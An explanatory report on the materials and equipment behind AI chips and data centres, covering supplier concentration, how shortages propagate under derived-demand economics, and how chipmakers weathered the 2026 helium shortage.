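# Limiting the materials and parts behind frontier AI: what it could delay and what it would cost

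## What goes into an AI chip and a data centre, and who supplies it?

An AI chip is a processor designed for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Companies train and run AI models on thousands of these chips at once, and the computing power the chips provide is known as "compute". Frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day, uses the most compute. Making the chips requires helium, neon, very pure quartz, acids, metals and specialised machines, including one type that only one company can build. The data centres that house them need transformers, cable and optical fibre. Some of these inputs come from a handful of countries, and one comes largely from a single small town, so a shortage could slow the growth of AI. It could also hurt hospitals, carmakers and other buyers of the same goods.

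Supply can fail through accident or war. Two quartz mining companies in North Carolina closed ahead of Hurricane Helene in September 2024, according to Konvoy's investor newsletter *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026). The Oregon Group, a research firm for investors, estimates that war in the Middle East disrupted up to a third of the world's helium in 2026. Rival states can also withhold materials from each other. China banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in 2023 and announced controls on seven rare-earth elements in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Finally, governments could limit an input by law or treaty to slow AI. This has only been proposed, so most of the evidence about how it would work has to come from the accidents and trade disputes.

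### From quartz to data centre

The silicon in an AI chip starts as quartzite, a common rock. Furnaces use carbon to remove the oxygen, leaving silicon metal, which goes mainly to makers of aluminium alloys and silicones (Schnebele, 2026, *Silicon*, US Geological Survey). Chemical plants purify some of the metal into polysilicon, the grade needed for solar cells and chips. A wafer maker then melts the polysilicon in a crucible, draws a single large crystal from the melt and saws it into discs 30 centimetres across. Japanese and South Korean firms do most of this work, according to *From Mine to Microchip*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

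The crucible needs a different and much rarer quartz. It has to hold molten silicon without contaminating it, so its makers use natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities, and less than 10 for some products. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) lists two US producers, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and reports no economic substitute for most applications. The quartz does not become part of the chip, but wafer makers have to replace crucibles as they wear out.

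The silicon wafer next goes to a fab, or chip factory. For most leading AI processors, this is a TSMC plant in Taiwan. There the wafer goes through much the same cycle dozens of times. A machine coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from a few Japanese companies. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, a developing liquid washes part of the coating away, and etching tools cut the pattern into the layer beneath. The fab prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older deep-ultraviolet machines print the remaining layers. Their lasers run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon, so even a fab with many EUV machines needs neon.

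Fabs use hydrofluoric acid to etch patterns and clean wafers, according to the Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026). The acid is hydrogen fluoride dissolved in water, and chemical companies make hydrogen fluoride from the mineral fluorspar. Other etching steps use a plasma, which heats the wafer, and helium flowing behind the wafer carries the heat away. Fabs also use helium to find leaks in vacuum equipment and to carry other gases without reacting with them.

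Between these steps the fab adds traces of arsenic or boron to change how the silicon conducts, and lays down metal. Tungsten forms many of the contacts to the transistors, copper forms most of the wiring above them, and a thin film of tantalum stops the copper from seeping into its surroundings. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the fab before being cut into processors.

Memory makers, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make their chips on separate production lines using many of the same gases, resists and acids. For AI, they thin the finished chips, stack them and connect the layers with vertical copper columns to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the memory and processor on one base. This step uses specialised plants and its own materials, including resin films, fine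 glass cloth and solder.

A server maker mounts the packages on circuit boards and adds ordinary processors, storage, network cards, power supplies and cooling. The data-centre operator links thousands of servers with copper cable over short distances and optical fibre over longer ones. Small lasers turn the electrical signals into light for the fibre. Transformers lower the grid's voltage to a level the building can use. Their cores are made of thin sheets of electrical steel, an alloy of iron and silicon, and their windings are mostly copper.

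### Four kinds of input

The fab uses up gases and chemicals such as helium, neon, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, so it needs new deliveries for as long as it runs, unless it recovers what it has used. Large-volume users in the United States seldom recycle helium or rare gases, though closed-loop systems are spreading, according to *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026).

Silicon, copper and tungsten stay in the chip, in very small quantities. A blank wafer weighs about 130 grams and yields several dozen large AI processors. Ten million wafers would hold about 1,300 tonnes of silicon, while the world outside the United States made 4.6 million tonnes of silicon metal in 2025. Most tungsten used in the United States also goes into other products. Saloum (2026) estimates in *Tungsten* that about 60% of US consumption goes into hard carbide parts for cutting and drilling.

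Chipmaking machines use rare-earth magnets in their pumps and in the motors that position wafers. The magnets last for years, so a shortage would delay new machines and repairs long before it stopped a working fab. The strongest heat-resistant magnets also contain heavy rare earths such as terbium. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) found from shipping records that all the terbium the United States imported between 2021 and 2024 came from China.

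Data centres use far more copper, electrical steel and optical fibre than chips do. AI companies compete for these materials with power utilities, telephone companies and builders. Building construction alone accounts for 42% of US copper use, according to industry figures cited in *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026).

Leading AI processors are silicon chips, although gallium and germanium often come up in discussions of chip supply. Fabs add only minute amounts of germanium, in the very thin silicon-germanium layers they grow when building certain transistors. Some sources could give the impression that the two metals play a larger role. CSIS writes that germanium wafers can be found in computer processors, and Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, lists high-performance computers among the uses for gallium-based circuits.

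Gallium compounds handle high frequencies, high voltages and light better than silicon does, which suits them to radar, phone transmitters, power converters and lasers. In a data centre, they are mainly in the power supplies and optical links. The 73% of US gallium that Schnebele attributes to integrated circuits goes into gallium arsenide and gallium nitride chips, which are different products from GPUs. Most of the germanium in a data centre is in optical fibres, where a little germanium dioxide in the glass core keeps the light from escaping. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) ranks fibre first among US uses, ahead of infrared optics. A shortage of either metal would affect AI companies through their networking and power equipment.

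The table lists ten inputs. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the percentages are shares of world production in 2025, calculated from USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) and its chapters. The fluorspar figures are shares of US imports, from USGS's *Fluorspar* (2026). They understate China's role, since China mines more fluorspar than any other country.

| Input | Main use in AI hardware | Leading suppliers | Main users outside AI | Source |
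|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Cooling wafers and finding leaks in fabs; making optical fibre | United States 43%, Qatar 33%, Russia 9% | Laboratories, lifting gas, MRI scanners, aerospace | Goodin |
| Neon | Laser gas for deep-ultraviolet lithography | United States 14%; no published shares for other countries | Lamps, plasma displays | Goodin |
| Fluorspar, for hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning wafers | US imports, 2021–24: Mexico 64%, Vietnam 12%, China 10% | Aluminium, steel, refrigerants | USGS |
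| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for growing silicon crystals | United States leads; Spruce Pine alone 70–90% by a newsletter's estimate | Solar cells, optical fibre, lamps, specialty glass | Goodin; Konvoy |
| Silicon metal | Wafers | China 87%, Brazil 4%, Norway 3% (total excludes US output) | Aluminium alloys, silicones, solar cells | Schnebele |
| Copper | Chip wiring, cables, transformers | Mining: Chile 23%, Congo (Kinshasa) 14%, Peru 12%. Refining: China 48%, Congo (Kinshasa) 10% | Buildings, vehicles, appliances, power grids | Flanagan |
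| Tungsten | Contacts inside chips | China 79%, Vietnam 4%, Kazakhstan 3% | Cutting tools, drilling, special steels | Saloum |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fab machines | China 69%, United States 13%, Australia 7% | Electric motors, catalysts, glass, polishing | USGS |
| Gallium | Power electronics, lasers for optical links | China 99% | Radar, phones, LEDs | Schnebele |
| Germanium | Optical fibre | China leads; no official share | Infrared optics, satellite solar cells, radiation detectors | Tolcin |

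The germanium row has a blank because no reliable figure is available. The Payne Institute puts China's share at 88%, while CSIS gave both 68% and about 60% in one earlier report. Tolcin warns that the available estimates are hard to verify because most producers do not publish their output.

China's position in minerals depends more on processing than on geology. It ranked first in 39 of the 77 mineral commodities that USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) covers for 2023, while its share of the world's reserves was much smaller. For example, China mines about 8% of the world's copper but refines almost half.

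Producing a large share of a raw material also doesn't reliably give a country the power to stop a fab. China makes most of the world's silicon metal, but the wafers come largely from Japan, the crucible quartz from North Carolina and the EUV machines from the Netherlands. The United States leads in helium but imports all of its gallium. Any government that tried to restrict the supply chain alone would control only a few of the inputs and would depend on rivals or allies for others.

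### Why by-products respond slowly to price

When the price of an ordinary commodity rises, producers dig or pump more of it. Several of the inputs in the table do not work this way, because they come out of plants that exist to make something else. For a by-product metal such as gallium, output is roughly the product of three numbers:

by-product output = tonnes of host material processed × by-product content per tonne × fraction recovered

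A higher gallium price barely affects how much alumina refineries produce, because gallium is a tiny part of their revenue, and it doesn't change how much gallium the ore contains. It can raise only the fraction of gallium recovered, and only if someone installs or restarts the recovery equipment.

Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium on average. A refinery dissolves bauxite in a caustic liquor to extract alumina, then reuses the liquor, so gallium builds up in it. According to the Payne Institute, concentrations typically reach 30 to 80 parts per million, and extraction becomes profitable at about 80 to 100. Many refineries therefore don't extract the gallium. Germanium similarly comes from the dust of zinc smelters and the ash of some coals.

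Germanium metal averaged $1,392 a kilogram in Europe in 2023 and $4,100 in 2025. Tolcin reports that a Tennessee zinc mine whose concentrate contained germanium suspended work in November 2023 and stayed shut throughout the rise. The higher germanium price was evidently not enough to justify reopening it. The South Korean smelting company Korea Zinc did decide to build a germanium recovery plant, but it expects to start production only in the first half of 2028, at about 10 tonnes a year.

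Schnebele estimates that existing plants outside China can still produce about 120 tonnes of gallium a year. They made about 9 tonnes in 2025, even though the average price of US imports rose by roughly 30% that year. China's past expansion probably explains much of the caution. Beijing required its aluminium producers to install gallium recovery, and Chinese output rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015. By the Payne Institute's account, this drove producers in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan and Britain out of the business. Anyone investing in a plant today has to worry about another such surge. The market is also small. US imports of gallium metal were worth only about $15 million in 2025, and the economist Ian Lange warns in AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* that new supply could crash the market.

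Supply could still grow. The Payne Institute calculates that alumina refineries in the G7 countries could yield 97 tonnes of gallium a year, about five times what the United States consumes. With subsidies or guaranteed purchases, they might reach that output, though it would take years.

Helium forms through radioactive decay deep underground and collects in a few natural gas deposits, according to *Helium under pressure*, an article from the Qatar Financial Centre (QFC). Qatar separates it from gas it processes for export as liquefied natural gas. How much gas Qatar sells depends on the gas market, and if the gas plant stops, helium production stops too. New sources are appearing, some in deposits without oil or gas. Goodin lists six helium operations that opened in the United States in 2025, but national production rose only from 80 to 81 million cubic metres.

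Air is an effectively unlimited source of neon, but recovering the gas requires extra equipment on large air-separation plants that mainly produce oxygen, nitrogen and argon. In 2025, 274 US operations produced argon, but only a small number produced neon.

Because helium and gallium are by-products of natural gas and aluminium production, a government trying to slow AI could restrict their recovery or sale without restricting gas or aluminium production, which would keep the direct cost down. But the restriction would also raise prices for every other user, and those users could not count on new producers to add supply soon.

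### New shipments and chips already at work

Gases, resists and wafers all go into new hardware. An AI chip already in a data centre needs electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts, and it will go on working whether or not anyone delivers neon to the fab that made it. A shortage of inputs therefore cuts new shipments, the chips that makers deliver in a given period. It touches the installed stock, meaning all the AI chips already working in data centres, only by slowing its growth:

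stock at year's end = stock at the start + shipments − retirements

Suppose the world has one million AI chips, receives another million a year at a steady rate and retires none. If deliveries stop for three months and then resume at the old rate, the stock at the end of the year is 1.75 million instead of 2 million, which is 12.5% lower, and it reaches 2 million three months late. If a shortage instead halves deliveries for the whole year, the stock still grows by half, to 1.5 million, and reaches 2 million six months late. These delays would be shorter if makers caught up on lost production, and longer if the shortage also held up the building of new fabs.

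Counting the chips lost in a missed year of deliveries somewhat understates the loss of compute, because each new generation does more work per chip and the missing chips would have been the fastest in the stock. A processor takes months to get from blank wafer to working server, and companies hold reserves along the way, so if a fab runs out of a gas in January, deliveries to data centres may not fall until the summer.

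If chip shipments stopped completely, existing chips would keep running until they failed or became too expensive to operate. Their owners could move some of them from serving customers to frontier training. A large AI company could therefore keep training for some time, while a newcomer with no chips of its own would have to rent them from existing owners.

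## When does a shortage of a material reduce the number of AI chips?

A fab that loses part of its gas supply has five buffers: it can run down its stocks, reuse gas, change its process to need less, look for a new supplier, or outbid another buyer, who is then left short. Its output falls only when these buffers together can't cover the gap. They take anywhere from days to a decade to work.

### Five buffers

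The most detailed measurements come from outside chipmaking. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, China blocked exports of rare earths. *Novel indicators for the quantification of resilience in critical material supply chains* (Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues, 2017) traces how the supply chain for neodymium magnets responded, using a record of 220 events and interviews with 16 experts. For each response, it estimates how soon the response took effect, how fast it grew and how far it could go. The paper describes the figures below as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Dysprosium is a rare earth that helps the magnets withstand heat.

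| Response | Delay | Growth per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing on stockpiles | None | Immediate | Size of the stockpile |
| Substituting other magnets or designs | Months to 5 years | 10% of the market | 20–50% of the market |
| Using less dysprosium per magnet | 2–3 years of research, then 1–5 years to adopt | 15% of the market | Half the dysprosium |
| Mining more outside China | 1–13 years | 4% of the market | Size of reserves |
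| Recycling | 5–8 years | Under 1% of the market | Amount of scrap recovered |

How long a stockpile lasts depends on the size of the shortfall:

months of cover = months of normal use in stock ÷ fraction of deliveries lost

A fab with three months of gas in stock can run for ten months if it loses 30% of its deliveries, but only three if it loses all of them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found media estimates that chipmakers held between one and twelve months of neon, with smaller companies holding less. Major Asian chipmakers began 2026 with several months of helium in stock, according to a Moody's assessment reported in SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others*.

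Companies can also make a shortage worse by building stockpiles after it has begun. In 2010, the Japanese trader Santoku already held about a year's supply of rare earths as grinding waste. Its customers demanded two years' supply, so it bought another year's worth at the peak price and could not recover the cost. Sprecher and colleagues conclude that this kind of buying turned a disruption into a crisis.

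Recycling inside a fab makes its stock of a material last longer. A fab that recaptures 80% of its gas needs only a fifth of its usual deliveries, so a three-month stock lasts fifteen months. Several Chinese firms are developing helium systems that recover up to 98%, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. Recycling helps only once the equipment is installed, and a fab that already recycles most of its gas has little more to gain. It also works only for materials that survive the process. Helium does, but hydrogen fluoride reacts with the layers it etches. Recovering materials from discarded products is much harder. Companies announced at least seven magnet-recycling plants between 2011 and 2013, yet Sprecher and colleagues found almost no recycled material on the market.

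Substitution was the largest response to the 2010 embargo. Some manufacturers switched to a lower grade of magnet almost at once. Redesigning a consumer product took several months, a car part about a year, and aerospace and defence equipment up to five years. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of copper to show that manufacturers more often reduce their use of a material than abandon it. Copper has cost more than 3.5 times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, but users haven't made the switch to aluminium that analysts had long expected once copper cost three times as much.

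Some materials have no substitute. Gavin Harper, a materials researcher at the University of Birmingham, told Axios that helium has no replacement in high-tech and medical uses (*Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies*, 2026). Over several years, though, a shortage can push industries to innovate. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* finds that China's rare-earth restrictions prompted new technology that may have left some industries abroad stronger.

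New supply comes fastest from plants that already exist. Rare-earth output outside China began to rise within a year of the embargo, because mines that mainly produced other metals started recovering more rare earths. It grew from 3,500 tonnes before the crisis to 16,000 in 2014. New mines took 4 to 13 years from announcement to production, and refineries can take even longer, according to Akimitsu. But for helium, Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* reports that no major exporter, except possibly Russia, could raise output much in the short term.

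Paying more works within days or weeks, but only by moving existing supply from one user to another, so it stops working when nobody is left to outbid. It determines who bears a shortage while slower buffers take effect.

### Why chipmakers can outbid other users

A chipmaker wants helium only because it wants to make chips. Economists call this derived demand, and the standard account is in Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890). Marshall imagined a strike by plasterers. Builders can't finish houses without them, but plastering is a small part of the cost of a house, so even a 50% rise in plasterers' wages would hardly raise the price of houses or reduce the number people buy. Builders would bid against each other for the few plasterers still at work.

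Marshall gave four conditions under which a shortage can make an input's price soar:

- The input has no good substitute at a moderate price.
- Buyers of the finished product will pay much more rather than go without it.
- The input makes up a small part of the product's cost.
- Suppliers of the other inputs will accept lower prices when output falls, leaving more money for the scarce one.

Process gases in a fab fit these conditions well. Some have no substitute, and the gases cost little compared with the chips. The fab's owner has already paid for a building and machines that have few other uses, so it will keep producing as long as sales cover the running costs. According to Marshall, the most a maker will pay for an input is the selling price of the product minus the cost of everything else that goes into it. The maker of a profitable chip could therefore pay much more than usual for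 a gas.

The economist John Hicks turned the argument into a formula in 1932. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simple version, which assumes that the other inputs stay available at a constant price:

λ = σ(1 − κ) + ηκ

Here λ is the percentage by which purchases of the input fall when its price rises by 1%, κ is the input's share of production cost, and η is the percentage by which sales of the product fall when the product's price rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the maker replaces the input with others as it becomes relatively more expensive, and is zero if each chip needs a fixed amount of gas.

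Suppose a chipmaker spends $1 on gas for every $1,000 of production cost, so κ is 0.001. It can't replace the gas, so σ is zero, and η is 1.5. Then λ is 0.0015, and a 10% increase in the gas price reduces the chipmaker's purchases by 0.015%. Now suppose gas makes up 30% of other users' costs, they can partly replace it (σ = 0.5), and η is again 1.5. Their λ is 0.8, so the same increase reduces their purchases by 8%. The difference comes almost entirely from substitution and cost share, since even if η were 5 for chips, the chipmaker's λ would be only 0.005.

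A small cost share does not always protect a buyer's supply. Hicks found that a small share makes demand for an input less sensitive to price only if η is greater than σ, meaning that customers can give up the product more easily than its maker can replace the input. *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson, 1988) explains this condition and the long dispute over it. For a gas with no substitute, σ is about zero, so the condition holds. It might not hold for the copper in a data centre's cables, which aluminium can sometimes replace.

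A material's share of total cost also changes as its price rises. Hicks treated this share as constant, which Chirinko and Mallick identify as a slip in his derivation. *Marshall's Rules for Derived Demand* (Pemberton 1989) gives numerical examples in which the usual rules produce wrong answers for this reason. The correction hardly matters to a chipmaker unless the price change is very large, in which case a gas that was a trivial expense can become a major one.

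The 2026 helium shortage fits the theory. In Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, a Moody's analyst says that chip companies have "almost no sensitivity to high helium prices" and that their profit margins let them outbid nearly all other users. In earlier shortages, chipmakers' bids left drug companies and medical imaging short of helium, according to *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, a New York Times report republished in the Oman Observer.

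Akimitsu uses the same cost-share reasoning to argue that the danger to AI from a scarce mineral is losing the supply altogether, since a higher price hardly matters. That is right if a country stops all sales to chipmakers. In a general shortage, however, chipmakers stay supplied because they will pay the higher price, as long as other users still have material to give up.

### How much other users lose

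Suppose the world produces 100 units of a gas, of which chipmakers use 20 and everyone else uses 80. Supply then falls by 30 units, when stocks have run out and nobody has had time to recycle more or find a substitute. If the chipmakers outbid everyone else, they keep their 20 units and chip production doesn't change. The other users' supply falls from 80 units to 50, a loss of 37.5%.

The elasticities above give almost the same answer. If the other users' λ stays at 0.8, the price must rise about 80% for them to cut their purchases to 50 units. That adds 0.08% to the cost of making chips, and chipmakers' purchases fall from 20 units to about 19.98.

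If chipmakers outbid everyone else, supply has to fall by 90% to halve their use to 10 units, because the other users lose all 80 of their units first. With the same elasticities, the price would have to rise almost 600-fold. Gas would then make up more than a third of the cost of a chip, and the other users would together buy about half a unit.

If an input has an AI share of 90%, as a part designed mainly for AI servers might, AI companies use 90 of every 100 units and everyone else uses 10. The first 10 units of any cut still come from the other users, and after that every lost unit comes from AI companies. A 30% cut leaves AI companies with 70 units, 22% fewer than before. Halving their use requires a 55% cut, in which the other users lose all 10 of their units and AI companies lose 45. In the gas example, the other users lost 80 units and AI companies lost 10.

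The general rule follows from subtraction. Let *a* be the AI share and *c* the fraction of supply lost once the other buffers have run out. If AI buyers outbid everyone:

loss to other users = c ÷ (1 − a), up to 100%

loss to AI = (c − (1 − a)) ÷ a, or zero if c is smaller than 1 − a

cut needed to reduce AI use by a fraction f = (1 − a) + af

In a shortage, supplies could go to the highest bidders, suppliers could reduce everyone's deliveries by the same proportion, or a government could require suppliers to serve AI buyers last. The table shows what it would take to halve AI use under each arrangement, starting from 100 units.

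| Who gets the material | AI share 20%: supply lost | AI share 20%: others lose | AI share 90%: supply lost | AI share 90%: others lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI buyers first | 90 | 80 of 80 | 55 | 10 of 10 |
| Everyone in proportion | 50 | 40 of 80 | 50 | 5 of 10 |
| AI buyers last | 10 | 0 of 80 | 45 | 0 of 10 |

The side effects of limiting a material depend on how much of it goes to AI and which buyers are served first. If supply goes to the highest bidders, limiting a widely used material to slow AI would also harm many other users. The effects would fall much more on AI if it used a large share of the material. Serving AI buyers last would protect other users whatever AI's share, but the supplier would have to know what each buyer does with the material and prevent resale.

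A real shortage of a common material would probably reduce AI chip production less than the example suggests, because chipmakers also make chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. Suppose only 5 of the chipmakers' 20 units of gas, or 5% of the total supply, go into AI chips, and that AI chips earn the most per unit of gas. When gas runs short, a company making several kinds of chip will cut the least profitable ones first. Supply would then have to fall by 95% before AI chip production fell at all, and by 97.5% to halve it.

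The AI share of demand can also shrink during a shortage. If chipmakers install equipment that recaptures 80% of their gas, they need only 4 fresh units instead of 20. Total demand falls to 84 units, and the chipmakers' share drops from 20% to less than 5%. At first, this frees 16 units for other users. But a government trying to restrict chipmaking by limiting the gas supply would then have to take even more from everyone else.

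A count of units doesn't measure how important each unit is. Among the other users, those least able to pay lose their supply first, whether they fill party balloons or run a university laboratory.

### When the highest bid does not decide

Industrial-gas suppliers sell much of their output under long contracts. In a shortage they put customers on allocation, delivering only part of what each one used to buy. In practice the order of priority looks similar to an auction's, though allocation could spread the loss more evenly. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth puts chipmakers first, according to Tom's Hardware, with other industries facing cuts before them. Researchers rank low, alongside sellers of party balloons, he says in Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin*. Contracts therefore seem to strengthen chipmakers' advantage more than they weaken it. They can hurt a small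 fab that buys on the open market, but the leading AI processors come from some of the gas suppliers' largest customers.

A government can change the order in which buyers lose supply. Trivium China expects that in a long helium shortage, suppliers might face pressure to favour hospital scanners, defence customers, frontier research and "national champion chipmakers" over smaller fabs. This would protect some medical users who would otherwise be outbid, but also the most advanced chip production. The Moody's analyst similarly says that the United States, the largest helium producer, has a strong interest in keeping chipmakers supplied. A government could instead put AI chips last, as in the bottom row of the table, but these reports describe political pressure to favour chipmakers.

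Transport problems can leave chipmakers short of helium even if they have contracts and can outbid other buyers. Helium travels as a very cold liquid in special containers, and the war in the Middle East stranded about 200 of them, according to Oman Observer. Suppose the chipmakers in the example get all 20 of their units by a route that carries 40 of the world's 100. If the route closes, the world loses 40% of its supply, but the chipmakers lose all of theirs until suppliers can redirect gas and containers from elsewhere. Fabs could then stop while balloon sellers on another continent still had gas. While the route is closed, the relevant figure is the chipmakers' share of the gas that can reach them.

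Purity divides a market in much the same way. *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) compared the purity that chipmakers need with the highest grades sold to other industries. The difference was small for neon and copper but large for silicon, germanium and gallium. Ordinary silicon metal has many buyers, but the plants that purify it for chipmakers, to 99.999999999% or better, have few other customers. The paper counts only 35 factories worldwide that can make single-crystal wafers.

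If those factories failed, chipmakers could not replace the lost supply by outbidding aluminium producers for ordinary silicon metal. A limit on the purest grade would harm chipmaking and do much less damage to other industries, although it would still affect chips for phones and cars. New suppliers of a pure material also have to prove its quality. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company Guangdong Huate Gas has mass-produced helium at 99.9999% purity and obtained certification from ASML.

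Finally, supply can be cut too suddenly for buyers to fix the shortage by paying more. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat which found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, especially when the input was specific and hard to replace. Suppose a fab has one month of gas in stock and its deliveries stop for three months. If no other shipment can arrive in time, it loses two months of production, about 17% of its annual output. The world's supply of the gas that year might fall by only a few percent, and most other users might hardly notice.

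The loss of chips stops growing once deliveries resume, and buyers may then hold more stock to prepare for the next interruption. Sprecher and colleagues found that after the rare-earth crisis, Japanese car companies kept 6 to 12 months of supply, while European companies still kept only 2 to 5 weeks.

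## What happened to chipmaking when helium, neon and quartz supplies failed?

The helium shortage of 2026 tested chipmakers' buffers harder than any earlier shortage of a chip material. The world lost about a third of its helium supply in March and had not recovered it by December. TSMC still shipped about 10% more wafers in the third quarter than a year earlier.

### How the world lost Qatar's helium

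Qatar produced about 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, out of roughly 190 million worldwide. All of Qatar's helium came from Ras Laffan, an industrial complex on the Persian Gulf, and ships leaving the Gulf must pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait closed in February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. In early March, the state company QatarEnergy stopped production at the site and declared force majeure, which releases a supplier from its contracts when events beyond its control prevent delivery.

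Reports disagree about when Iran struck Ras Laffan. Tom's Hardware gives 28 February, while CBS News and Arab News' *Qatar to begin LNG production from North Field East expansion* give March. March is the better date for the strikes that did the lasting damage, because Arab News was reporting a December speech by Saad Al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister and the head of QatarEnergy, long after the company had inspected its plants. Tom's Hardware was writing in the first weeks of the war.

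The strait's closure reduced the world's helium supply far more than the missile strikes did. The strikes damaged two of Qatar's gas liquefaction units, which account for about 17% of its capacity to export liquefied natural gas (LNG). According to Tom's Hardware, QatarEnergy said the damage would cut its annual helium exports by 14%, which is about 9 million cubic metres, or less than 5% of world supply. The rest of the loss came from undamaged plants that had stopped or could not ship. An analyst quoted by the Indian magazine Business Today says the attacks alone removed more than 5 million cubic metres a month, but that is roughly Qatar's entire monthly output.

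In June, it seemed the shortage might end soon. Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) cited a source who said the undamaged plants could return to full output within a month. A week later, Qatar's prime minister predicted normal LNG production in a few weeks, according to CNN's *Qatar to resume normal LNG production "within a few weeks"* (2026). But in November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the loss at about 30% of world helium supply.

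China made the shortage worse in July by temporarily banning helium exports. It produces little helium but refines and distributes the gas for chipmakers across Asia. Industry executives told Business Today that China wanted to protect its own supply, not to target foreign chipmakers. Danish Faruqui, head of the consultancy Fab Economics, expected China to also buy more of Russia's helium, leaving less for fabs in Taiwan and South Korea.

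Tom's Hardware reported price increases of 40% to 100% in the spring. By the time of the Chinese ban, Fab Economics put liquid helium at $85 to $110 a litre for buyers without long-term contracts, about double the pre-war price. Buyers with contracts paid $22 to $35, up from $15 to $22. A former executive of the gas supplier Air Liquide told CBS News that by October, spot prices had tripled since the start of the war.

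### What helium does in a fab

Many of a fab's machines work in a vacuum, where a wafer has trouble losing the heat it absorbs from a plasma or ion beam. The wafer rests on a cooled plate, but the two touch at only a few points, and the vacuum between them conducts almost no heat. The machine therefore feeds a little helium into the gap. Helium atoms are light and fast, so they carry heat to the plate well, and they don't react with anything if they leak into the chamber. Without helium, the wafer would heat up unevenly and the machine would etch some areas faster than others. When a fab implants arsenic or boron, a temperature change of even a fraction of a degree can affect where the atoms end up, according to Tom's Hardware.

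Technicians also use helium to find leaks. They spray it around the outside of a vacuum chamber, and an instrument connected to the inside detects any atoms that get through.

Chipmakers can't easily replace helium with hydrogen, which conducts heat better but burns and reacts with many materials, or with neon, which is inert but conducts heat less well and costs far more. Surya Iyer, president of the Minnesota chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, told CBS News that 40% to 50% of the machines in a fab use helium, and that a fab with none would have to shut down.

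The amount of helium each wafer needs is much less certain. Faruqui told Business Today that a wafer made with a 2-nanometre process, the most advanced now in mass production, takes about 240 litres of liquid helium. That can't be right, because a litre of the liquid becomes about 0.75 cubic metres of gas. Each wafer would therefore use about 180 cubic metres, and just over a million wafers would use up the world's annual output. The whole chip industry consumes only about a fifth of the world's helium, according to a trade association cited by CBS News. That is about 38 million cubic metres. If TSMC had used all of that in 2025, its 15 million wafers would have averaged 3.4 litres of liquid each.

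The cost also suggests that Faruqui's figure is too high. At the prewar contract prices he gives, 240 litres of helium would cost at least $3,600. TSMC's revenue and gross margin for the third quarter of 2026 imply that it spent about $3,500 on everything needed to make an average wafer. A 2-nanometre wafer costs more than the average, but the same article describes helium as a small part of a chipmaker's costs. Newer processes may well use more helium per wafer than older ones, as Faruqui says, but they probably use a small fraction of the amount he gives.

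### How chipmakers kept their supply

Asian chipmakers depended heavily on Qatar when the war began. South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases there, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

Chipmakers' helium stocks could cover only the first part of the shortage. A helium consultant cited by Tom's Hardware said chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. Manish Rawat, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, gave Business Today an estimate of two to six weeks for leading fabs and up to eight for the most important ones. The director of a Taiwanese think tank thought TSMC had enough for "several months".

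A Taiwanese fab that held enough stock for six weeks of normal use and lost 88% of its deliveries at the start of March would have run out after just under seven weeks, in the second half of April. A three-month stock would have lasted until the middle of June. Shipments already at sea would have added a little time. Recycling would also have helped, but Rawat expected even fabs with advanced recycling systems to last only six to ten weeks without fresh gas. Fabs that were still running normally in the autumn must have found new deliveries.

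Most of these came from the United States. Its share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and other inert gases rose from less than 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單*. Wang (2026) found from customs data that the United States was the leading helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan by mid-July (*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

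These shares may overstate how much of the lost supply was replaced. If Qatar's 88% had vanished, the American share of what remained would have risen from 4% to about a third without any extra shipments. Export data are better evidence, and US helium exports rose 70% after the war began, according to Census Bureau figures cited by CBS News.

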